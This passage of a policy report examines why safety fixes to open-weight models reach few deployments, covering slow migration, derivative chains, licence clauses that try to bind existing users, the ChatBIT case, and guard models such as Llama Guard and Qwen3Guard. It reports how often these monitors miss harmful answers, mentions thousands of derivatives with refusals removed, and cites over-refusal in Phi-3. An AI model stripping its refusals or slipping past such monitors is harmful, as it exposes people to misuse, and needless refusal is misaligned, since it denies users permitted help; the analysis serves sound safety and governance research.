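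Firms also have practical reasons to keep an older model. A team adjusts its prompts for one model until the answers are good enough, then runs regression checks, which repeat a fixed set of past cases after every change to see whether anything has got worse. A new model may do better on average and still fail some cases that the old one handled. Li and colleagues suggest that a version that has passed this process can remain the stable choice after stronger models appear, although they did not measure how often that happens.

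Closed models offer a useful comparison because their users eventually have to move. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was withdrawing. Kim estimates that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date, and that the median migration came 39 days after it. Not every application was broken in the meantime, since some were no longer in active use. Longer notice was associated with earlier moves. When OpenAI announced the end of one service a year ahead, only 13% of the migrations came after the shutdown.

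Kim's data cover only projects that eventually moved and that named the old model in a description of the change. Even so, they suggest that many developers leave a working model alone until something forces them to switch, and an open-weight model has no shutdown date to do that. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, so careful testing probably explains only part of the delay, and the rest may be inattention.

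Moving takes the most work for people who have fine-tuned a model. In Kim's sample, applications that relied on prompts alone needed a median of six added lines of code, while the 62 fine-tuned applications needed 693. Kim attributes this to the new base model making the earlier fine-tuning useless. The same applies to open weights. A fine-tune is often a small file of adjustments to one particular set of weights, and it doesn't work on another set. The owner has to train again, and may no longer have the original data or contractor.

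Hardware can also keep users from moving to the safer version. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. At half a byte per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If the fix comes only in a 35-billion-weight model, which needs more than 17 gigabytes, the laptop's owner can't use it.

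Some users dislike the safer version because it adds refusals or, as with Stable Diffusion 2.0, removes something they valued. Others will never hear about the problem, because the developer has no list of users to contact and most operators would never see a fault as rare as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's file upload.

### Why a repair doesn't reach derivatives

If fine-tuning changes the original weights *W* by *D*, the derivative is *W* + *D*, and it stays that way when the developer repairs the original to *W* + *R*. The derivative's maker could try adding the developer's changes to get *W* + *D* + *R*. This takes little compute, and the unlearning correction K-FADE works much like this. But the two sets of changes can interfere, so the maker has to test the result for both the flaw and the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to add. Repeating the fine-tuning on the repaired model is safer, but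 takes as much compute as it did the first time.

Chains of derivatives make this worse. One person may fine-tune a model, another may merge the result with a second model, and a third may compress the merged version to run on a laptop. If half the people at each stage pass the repair on, only an eighth of the laptop copies will have it. The one-half rate is invented, and is probably too high for volunteers who uploaded a model once and lost interest.

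People also keep building on older models. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives, even though both companies had released few models in the previous year. The count leaves out versions repackaged to run on people's own machines, so it misses many of the copies that ordinary users run.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that documentation becomes sparser with each generation of derivatives. About 30% of derivatives had descriptions containing automatically generated text. A warning on the original model's page is therefore unlikely to survive several generations, and licence terms can disappear in the same way.

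### Tracing a model's descendants

A developer who wants to warn the makers of derivatives has to find them first. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) identified derivatives by having people look for a declared parent model in each model's description, files or accompanying paper. It did not count models that shared only a design or some code.

Lambert and Brand count derivatives using the Hugging Face field for naming a model's parent, which misses any derivative whose maker left it blank. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that filling in the field is optional and nobody checks the answer. Over 60% of the models on the site document no parent.

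Software companies often identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents. This works poorly for identifying open-weight models because, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes, the hash stops matching after any change to the weights, even a single step of fine-tuning. Developers can also hide watermarks in a model, but they have to do so before release, so watermarks can't help identify a model released without them.

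Several recent methods compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative resembles its parent much more than it resembles a separately trained model. But separately trained models of the same design also look somewhat alike. *Training Leaves Traces* therefore removes the pattern they share and compares what remains. Because its score is symmetric, it can show that two models are related but not which came first, which requires other evidence, such as release dates. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish between models of separate origin, models from the same series and models with a common base.

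Bin Adil and Aamir have turned the idea into a tool. It samples about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with samples from known models. The full download of a 7-billion-weight model is about 15 gigabytes. The tool then gives a verdict with a probability, or no verdict if the evidence is weak. It can also analyse merged models. If someone mixes 70% of model A with 30% of model B, each merged weight is approximately 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*. The sampled weights follow the same formula, so the tool can solve for the proportions.

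These methods are promising for finding public copies, though the tool's makers have so far published an inferred family tree of only 55 models. The methods require access to the weights, so they can't check models on private machines or most hosted services. A match shows only that one model descends from another. Somebody still has to test whether the derivative has the flaw, and then persuade its maker to act.

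### A worked example of slow migration

Suppose 8% of the deployments still on the old version move to the repaired one each month. After *t* months the share still on the old version is

S(*t*) = 0.92*ᵗ*.

If 8% of the remaining users move to the safer version each month, half have moved after a little over eight months, and about 37% (0.92¹²) are still on the old version after a year. Progress slows because each month's 8% comes from a smaller group, so the old version's share takes about three years to fall to 5%.

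The 8% is illustrative, not measured. Owners of exposed Ollama servers upgraded their software far more slowly, while Llama users on OpenRouter left far faster. A constant rate is probably too optimistic for most models, because the people who can move easily go first, and some of the others have pinned their version and will never move. New users may also keep choosing the old model, as some seem to have done with Llama 3.

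The table compares three cases, and in each one 8% of the deployments move in the first month. All percentages are shares of the original number of deployments.

| Assumption | Still on the old version after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of those remaining move each month | 37% | 14% |
| 40% never move, and the others move at a steady rate | 51% | 42% |
| 8% of those remaining move each month, while newcomers add 2% of the original number | 53% | 35% |

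In the second case, about 13% of the people willing to move do so each month, which gives 8% overall at the start. This looks the same as the first case for a month or two, so a developer could easily expect too much from good early numbers. In the third case, use of the old version never falls below 25% of its original level, because at that point newcomers arrive as fast as others leave (8% of 25% is 2%). Stopping new installations would then help more in the long run than another reminder to existing users.

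### Determined misusers

People who want the old version because of its flaw don't follow this curve. Suppose 10,000 deployments run a model with a dangerous capability, and determined misusers control 50 of them. Each month, 8% of the other deployments still on the old model move to the safer version. Of those 9,950, about 3,660 remain on the old model after a year and about 495 after three years. The misusers keep all 50 of theirs, so the number of dangerous deployments hasn't changed, although the total still running the old model has fallen by about 95%.

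Migration also doesn't remove the old model. Even if every ordinary user switched, someone who had never run the old model could still download it from the developer's page or from anyone else's copy. The number of ordinary users still running it is therefore almost no guide to whether a misuser can get it. Casual misusers, though, tend to switch when the default changes.

People who want to misuse a model can also find copies that suit them better than the original because the refusals have been removed. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 such copies, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. The makers of these copies have no reason to adopt a successor's stronger refusals.

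As users leave, an old model might become slightly harder to use, because programmers stop testing new software with it and people stop answering questions about it. That would probably take years, and anyone who keeps the old software with the old weights can avoid most of the problem. Misusers are more likely to abandon the model because a stronger one has come out than because it has become harder to use.

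## Can a new licence bind people who already have the weights?

A developer normally can't make people give up an old version of a model by changing its licence. People who already have the weights keep the permission they received with them, and the new licence covers only later releases. Some licences contain clauses meant to reach further, and a group made up largely of lawyers has proposed much stronger ones. Even with such clauses, the developer would have to find the people who ignored the new terms and get a court to act against them.

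### Permissive licences and use restrictions

A permissive licence lets people use, change and pass on a model for almost any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they credit the developer and include the licence text. The best known are MIT and Apache 2.0, both originally software licences. Neither forbids harmful uses, so writing malware with an Apache-licensed model doesn't breach the licence, though it may be illegal.

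A developer can't easily add a list of forbidden uses to Apache 2.0 either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Apache grants broad rights without conditions on use, doesn't require users to accept it, and already lists everything people must do when they redistribute. The paper concludes that this leaves "no doctrinal room" for limits on use.

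Other licences do contain use restrictions, which forbid certain uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) offered an early template, adapted from Apache 2.0, that added forbidden uses and required anyone who passed on the software or a modified version to include the same restrictions. The idea of passing on the terms with the software came from the GPL, which requires modified versions to stay open source. Licences built this way are known as Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), and OpenRAIL-M is a common type for models.

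Large companies have also written their own licences. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence incorporates an acceptable-use policy, and Google's terms for Gemma 2 include a prohibited-use policy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* quotes the Gemma 2 requirement that anyone who shares the model "provide all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives a copy" of the agreement.

### What current models allow

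*Current Model Cards* found that 17.8% of the models it counted had custom licences with use policies, and another 3.4% were Gemma models, which have a separate policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reported in December 2025 that downloads had been shifting from open-use licences to licences with acceptable-use policies.

Several leading developers have nevertheless chosen permissive terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can run it on an isolated network without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. According to tianpan.co's *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026), recent Qwen text models, Mistral Small and DeepSeek V4 are also under Apache or MIT licences. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that DeepSeek's early releases had a stricter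 custom licence with use restrictions.

Licence terms can differ even within one model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights as under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion version as for non-commercial use only. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has an unusual condition, which Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, quoted in January 2026. It requires products that earn more than a set amount a month to prominently display the model's name.

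| Model | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Recent Qwen text models, Mistral Small, DeepSeek V4 | Apache 2.0 or MIT | None |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen Research License | Non-commercial use only |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot's own terms | High-earning products must display its name |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 Community License | Acceptable-use policy |
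| Gemma 2 | Gemma Terms of Use | Prohibited-use policy |

The Llama and Gemma rows apply only to the versions named, because a company can choose new terms for each release. If someone discovered a dangerous capability in a model from the first two rows, its developer would have no use restriction in the licence to enforce.

### Why a new licence covers only new releases

A person who obtains software under an open-source licence can keep using it under those terms indefinitely, even if the author changes the terms for later versions. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the settled understanding. The copyright grant in Apache 2.0 is expressly "irrevocable". The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, but open-source developers generally treat it as permanent too.

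When a common licence allows termination, it depends on something the user has done. Under version 3 of the GPL, a user who breaks the terms loses the licence unless they fix the breach in time. An Apache user who sues someone for patent infringement over the software loses the patent licence. Neither licence lets the author withdraw permission because they have found a fault.

Anyone who has an Apache-licensed model may also pass it on under Apache 2.0, so a person who downloads a mirror tomorrow gets the original terms even if the developer changes the licence on its own page today. In April 2024, Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face under an Apache licence, then quickly deleted it because the company had skipped a test for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared the files. Gagnon and colleagues note that Microsoft cannot retract the licence.

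### Clauses that try to reach existing users

OpenRAIL-M licences, including the one on early Stable Diffusion models, go further. *Stronger Together* (2023), a paper on combining licences with ethical charters, reprints a typical clause. The developer "reserves the right to restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model" in breach of the licence, and may update the model electronically. The user must "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

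This duty to update is probably the closest thing to a recall in a widely used licence, but it is weak. The clause sets no deadline and does not define reasonable effort. A firm could argue that it is reasonable to stay on a version that has passed its regression checks, especially if the new one refuses a quarter of harmless requests, as Phi-3-small did. It is also unclear whether a successor trained from scratch on different data counts as a version of the same model.

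The right to restrict use remotely is hard to exercise over downloaded weights, because they run without any contact with the developer. It also covers only uses that break the licence, so it doesn't apply to a firm that runs a flawed model within the terms.

The 2020 template includes a section on what happens after a breach. A developer could use such a clause to terminate the licence of someone who breaks its terms, but not to move a compliant user off a version with a newly discovered fault.

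### A licence that obliges users to update or stop

Gagnon and colleagues propose "Modifiable" licences to fill this gap. A developer would add a clause to an ordinary open-source licence and put an M in front of its name, as in M-MIT or M-Apache 2.0. The M-MIT clause lets the copyright holder require all licensees to "cease using the Software", to "update to a new version of the Software", or to accept limits on certain uses.

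The developer could use these powers only in good faith, to deal with shortcomings such as failed safeguards, to avoid legal liability or to prevent harm to society. It would have to treat all users alike, and it couldn't use the powers to hurt a competitor or start charging. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too.

Their example is a model that analyses how people move, released to help prevent workplace accidents. The developer learns that people are using it for mass surveillance and bans that use for everybody. If the model turned out to contain hidden malicious behaviour, the developer could consider revoking the licence completely. Users would have 30 days to comply in either case. The draft clauses don't include this period, so a developer who copied them word for word would not be telling users how long they had.

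Gagnon and colleagues argue that developers might release more models if they could later withdraw them, and that a forced switch is bearable because firms increasingly build applications to run on several models. They acknowledge that some users would avoid such licences and that replacing a model takes substantial testing and fine-tuning. Switching may therefore be harder than they suggest, particularly for a firm with its own derivative.

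The proposal does not affect models that people already hold under plain MIT or Apache licences. Suppose the developer of a future model with the clause discovers a dangerous capability and orders everyone to stop.

Most users might never hear about a new licence. Hubs store models with Git, a system for tracking versions of files, which can't send a message to people who have copied them. Gagnon and colleagues write that there is "no effective 'kill switch'", and suggest a mailing list that users must join, automatic notices from hubs, or the scanning tools that firms already use to check licences. The duty to pass on notices would probably help little, because people rarely pass on existing notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited models with permissive labels on Hugging Face. According to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an online article that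 summarises the audit, 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text that their own licences require, and the model's notice reached the final application in only 5.75% of cases.

The developer would then have to find out who had disobeyed. It could check hubs, public code and the models that inference providers advertise, but it couldn't see copies on private machines.

If the developer did find someone breaking the licence, it would normally have to sue them itself, because it granted the licence and victims of misuse generally couldn't enforce its terms. A company that gave the model away would struggle to show a financial loss, so it would mainly want a court order to stop the breach. It would also be paying lawyers to sue the users it had hoped to attract. A volunteer developer almost certainly wouldn't sue.

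Enforcement also depends on where the user is, because the draft clauses don't say which country's courts or law would apply. A developer could plausibly get a court order against a German manufacturer with a registered office, but would have much less chance against an anonymous account whose owner might live anywhere.

### Does anyone own the weights?

Every clause described so far assumes that the developer owns something it can license. That assumption is fairly safe for software, because copyright protects code. A copyright owner can act against people with whom it has no agreement, whereas a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be infringing copyright as well as breaching a contract.

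Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable, which makes it unclear whether there is anything to license. US copyright protects what people create, and a training program, not a person, sets the billions of numbers in a model. A developer could reply that people choose the data, the design and the training method, and that the weights result from those choices as a compiled program results from its source code. This seems the weaker argument, since the engineers couldn't predict or explain most of the individual numbers, but it isn't absurd.

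The question remains open. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no agreement on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights at all. Even where a licence does apply, it is unclear whether it covers altered models. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looks at speech models under Creative Commons licences, which were written for creative works, and notes that no court has decided whether a fine-tuned model counts as a "derivative".

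Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract law. It could probably hold someone to terms they had clicked to accept, but a person who took the same file from a mirror might never have agreed to anything. To cover such people, the 2020 template treats use of the software as acceptance, though it is uncertain whether a court would accept this. Henderson and Lemley add that US copyright law can override contract claims that amount to copyright under another name. When they wrote, no model developer had gone to court over such terms, although some had suspended accounts.

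This especially weakens the update-or-stop proposal. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a user who obtained them without agreeing to any terms may not need a licence to keep using them after the developer revokes it.

Henderson and Lemley think courts have good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, which can discourage honest research, restrict competition and "create quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". They would rather have legislatures define and restrict the bad uses, though they admit that this leaves developers with even fewer tools against misuse. By contrast, California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models.

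### How far restrictions survive in derivatives

A use restriction can influence only people who know about it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly restrictions disappear from view as people build models on other models. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and mapped 1,033,781 links between models and their derivatives. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with use restrictions, up to ten steps away.

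The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps. If *h* is the number of steps from the original, the fitted curve is roughly

R(*h*) = 2^(−*h*/1.31).

That gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The team also found that, after one step, only 38% of models had a public record complete enough to tell which terms applied. That share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

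Merging models loosened the terms slightly further. Makers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models that had both restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those where all the parents whose terms the team could classify had restrictions. Python software packages kept their licence restrictions better. Their licences also became looser in the first two steps, but then roughly levelled off. The researchers' explanation is that a program names the packages it depends on, while a derivative's maker has to choose to repeat the parent's terms.

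These figures measure what people can see on Hugging Face. The researchers stress that an obligation may still exist in law after its text has disappeared, and their classifier missed about 9% of restricted licences in a test. But a firm three steps down the chain that can't find a restriction is unlikely to follow it, or to receive a notice that the terms have changed.

Hubs could extend the seven-step limit. In the team's simulations, automatically copying the parent's licence extended the limit only when the hub applied the rule to more than half of the models with missing licences. Many derivatives had no ancestor with a readable licence to copy. Requiring every model to declare a licence, and treating a model as restricted when nothing upstream settled its licence terms, worked better. At 75% enforcement, this extended the limit to about 20 steps on average.

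Restrictions are dropped even more often when people put models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for programs that load popular Hugging Face models. They judged that 35.5% of the links between a model and an application (128,568 of 362,424) broke the model's licence. In most of these cases, a program under a permissive licence used a model with AI-specific terms. Only 0.4% of the applications built on such models kept AI-specific terms.

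The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assume that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. When they used a European Commission compatibility tool, which has no rules for AI-specific terms, the rate was 3.2%. An application that only fetches a model from the developer's page passes on no weights, so its author could argue that it doesn't have to include the terms. Many of the supposed breaches may therefore have no legal consequences. The 0.4% is still discouraging for a developer who hopes the licence will pass a warning on to an application's users.

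### ChatBIT and the limits of a ban

With Llama, Meta faced a case where the forbidden use was plain and the user was known. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned an older Meta model, Llama 2 13B, to gather and process military intelligence, and called the result ChatBIT.

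Meta's terms already banned military use, warfare and espionage. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a longer version of the report, includes a Meta spokesperson's statement that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

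That reply is self-serving but may be right about the scale. The researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice-president, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters couldn't confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or whether the military had put it into service.

The breach was unusually easy to detect because the researchers had published their work and named the model. Meta had legal grounds to act and knew which institution was responsible, but it had no practical remedy, since a US judgment would have little effect on a Chinese military academy. An update-or-stop clause would have given Meta the right to order the researchers to stop using Llama 2, but they were already using it without permission. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* reports that Meta later updated its policy on military use. The new wording could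 not have taken the weights away either.

### Whom a licence change moves

Licences have most effect on people who would rather comply than argue. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) is an example of voluntary compliance. It provides instructions for recreating some files computed from the weights of Gemma 2, rather than the files themselves, because Google's terms attach conditions to sharing such derivatives. Larger firms often have lawyers and licence-scanning software to make the same sort of decision, and they have much more to lose from a dispute. Meta's requirement that services with more than 700 million users obtain a separate licence applies to only a handful of companies, all of which Meta could easily identify.

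Developers can also act through model hubs. Hugging Face lets them require visitors to accept a licence and share contact details before downloading, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes. A developer could use those details to warn people about a fault, but the warning would miss everyone who used a mirror. A licence breach can also give a hub a reason to remove an upload.

Inference providers may be the easiest to move to a new model. They advertise the models they run, so a licence breach is visible, and one company's decision changes the model for all its customers. Some already pass the developer's terms on to customers. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that Microsoft's Azure has customers accept a model's licence for one type of hosted deployment.

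Even these organisations can usually keep an older version under its original terms, so the developer has to make the new version attractive. Stricter terms may make it less attractive. A company whose lawyers reject an M-MIT licence can stay on the flawed model under plain MIT or switch to a competitor's model.

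## What can a guard model block, and who has to run it?

A firm that keeps an older model under its original licence can still add a guard model to check prompts, answers or both. The older model's weights stay the same, so the firm can keep a version that has passed its regression checks. A guard also works with derivatives because it checks text, regardless of which weights produced it. A developer who finds a flaw could therefore offer one guard for the original model, its fine-tuned versions and its compressed copies, whereas a patch suits only the weights it was trained with.

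However, whoever operates the model has to install the guard, pay for the extra computing and put up with its mistakes.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first model in Meta's well-known series of guards, a fine-tuned version of the smallest Llama 2 model. The program around the chatbot sends the guard a single block of text containing an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it adds the numbers of the categories violated.

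The guard model checks the prompt and the answer separately because one can be harmful without the other. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells them to steal one from the zoo. The guard marks the question as safe and the answer as unsafe, under the category for planning crimes.

An operator can also choose how strict the guard is. Llama Guard gives a probability that a message is harmful, and an operator who blocks everything above 30% instead of 50% will stop more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones.

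Inan and colleagues had Meta's internal red team label 13,997 prompts, each with an answer, and trained the guard on three-quarters of them. Only 166 of the prompts concerned illegal weapons and 89 self-harm, compared with 3,915 about planning crimes. To teach the guard to follow whichever list of harm categories it was given, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe".

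A guard model that checks the prompt can stop a harmful request before the main model runs. One that checks the answer lets the main model refuse first, and blocks the answer only if it is harmful. Meta's description page for a later version, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports that in some internal tests, checking prompts reduced harmful output more than checking answers did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

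### The later versions

Meta has rebuilt the guard on each new generation of Llama. Llama Guard 2 and 3 came out in 2024. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the company aligned the series with a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, hoping that others would adopt the same standard. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion weights and accepts several images alongside text. Its 14 categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons capable of mass killing, and attempts to abuse a tool that runs code. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still listed it as the company's latest safeguard model in March 2026.

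On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. When the conversation included a single image, it caught 41% and wrongly flagged 9%. Compared with Llama Guard 3, it caught 4 percentage points more harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 3 points fewer harmless ones, but it caught slightly fewer harmful answers in the other languages.

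### Comparisons with other guards

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights and covers 119 languages and dialects. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer is supported by the documents it draws on. Training sets have grown since Google released ShieldGemma in 2024. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of safety in reasoning models, lists 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard built on Qwen3.

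Most comparisons use the F1 score, which combines recall *R*, the share of harmful items that a guard catches, with precision *P*, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for several guard models. WildGuard is an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Guard | English prompts | English answers | Chinese prompts | Prompts in 40 languages |
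|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9 | 67.5 | 44.1 | 41.7 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 70.0 | 65.9 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 85.8 | 79.9 | 55.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.0 |

Part of the gap in Chinese comes from a difference in policy. One of the three Chinese prompt tests is Alibaba's own set on politically sensitive topics, where Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8 and Qwen3Guard scored 88.6. Meta's list of categories covers no politically sensitive topics except false claims about elections. On the other two tests the gap was smaller but still large, with Llama Guard 3 averaging about 58 and Qwen3Guard about 83.

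Qwen3Guard's scores also benefit from the Qwen Team using whichever of the guard's two modes scored better on each test, a choice that a real operator wouldn't have. The modes differ in how they treat a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. Strict mode treats such content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The 8-billion-weight version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one set of English prompts, but 68.8 and 81.3 on another, whose labels were more permissive. These tests therefore partly measure whether a guard's makers agree with the people who labelled the test about what counts as unsafe. Meta gives this as its reason for not publishing comparisons with competitors.

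Other teams also rank Qwen3Guard above Llama Guard, although most of them are promoting guards of their own. *Exstill* (2026), a company paper, found the 4-billion-weight Qwen3Guard the strongest of the guards it tested, ahead of Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful answers, almost the same as Llama Guard 3, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 95% and 82%. But Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy on requests was slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's, which suggests that it also raised many more false alarms.

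*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, reports separately how often they miss harmful items and how often they wrongly flag harmless ones. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-weight version missed 50.2% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and wrongly flagged 4.8%, while WildGuard missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. General-purpose language models given the same task missed 18.2% on average and wrongly flagged 32.9%, so a dedicated guard seems worth having even if it is much smaller.

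### Unfamiliar material

Guards tend to do best on material like their training data. The first Llama Guard scored 0.945 out of 1 on prompts from Meta's own test set, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible blocking threshold. On ToxicChat, a public set of real users' conversations with a chatbot, it scored 0.626, still better than the two commercial moderation tools in the comparison.

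*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks, and suggests that guards may have seen benchmark prompts in training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces another guard, reports that the guard caught 99.9% of attacks in a Russian test set, but advises against treating the figure as an independent result because the guard had seen part of that set in training.

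A guard can also score well while adding little protection, if it catches requests that the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of 105 harmful requests that a model had answered. Suppose a model refuses 800 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a guard flags 760 of those plus 10 of the other 200. The guard has caught 77% of the harmful requests but prevented only 10 harmful answers.

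A guard model would add more protection to a model with weak refusals, such as Phi-2, or to a derivative whose refusals fine-tuning has weakened. Operators can measure the added protection by testing the guard on harmful requests that their own model answers.

### Guards that read a written policy

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard learn their categories in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 120 billion and 20 billion weights, instead applies rules that the operator writes. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, the guard takes the operator's policy as its standing instructions, reasons about the text, and ends its reply with a verdict of violation or safe. A school and a hospital can use the same guard with different policies.

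An operator can adapt a fixed-category guard to some extent. *TRACE* classifies Llama Guard as unable to accept user-defined categories, but Inan and colleagues gave the first version new ones. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules, the guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and two to four examples of each. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. However, this test mostly covered familiar subjects such as hate and violence.

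OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger model an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5%, so the extra training helped considerably. These scores look low because an item counts as correct only if the guard judges it correctly under every policy in the test. If there were ten policies, for example, and the guard judged each correctly 92.6% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right about 46% of the time.

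The policy-reading guard scores well on public tests, but not highest. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a small guard for checking answers, reports an average F1 of 80.9 for the policy-reading guard's 20-billion-weight version on six sets of answers, against 65.6 for the largest ShieldGemma. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better, and that the guard's reasoning takes time and computing power. Its own moderation system therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content the slower model should examine.

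### A capability that nobody had listed

If researchers discover that an open-weight model can help with a kind of attack that no guard's makers anticipated, the developer can write a rule for a policy-reading guard and publish it as a text file. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* says that changing a rule and putting it into service takes "hours, not weeks". OpenAI uses the same approach internally. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that OpenAI often launches new models with strict policies and adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the models.

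Checking that a rule works is probably harder than writing it, because the developer needs realistic examples of the new misuse and of similar harmless requests. For biological weapons, only a few people could write those examples, and they would have good reasons not to publish them. The guard may also lack the knowledge to apply the rule. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without any additional biology or cybersecurity data, so it concluded that its earlier tests of gpt-oss's worst-case risks still applied. The guard therefore probably knows no more about these subjects than gpt-oss does, and could fail to recognise a dangerous answer from a stronger model.

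Retraining a guard takes longer and can make it flag more harmless prompts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, further training raised Llama Guard 3's catch rate on the 105 answered requests from about 5% to about 90%. But it also raised the false-alarm rate from 1.6% to 29.6% on the harmless prompts in XSTest, the public test set on which Phi-3 refused too often. A more careful training recipe cut the false-alarm rate to 13.3% with almost the same catch rate.

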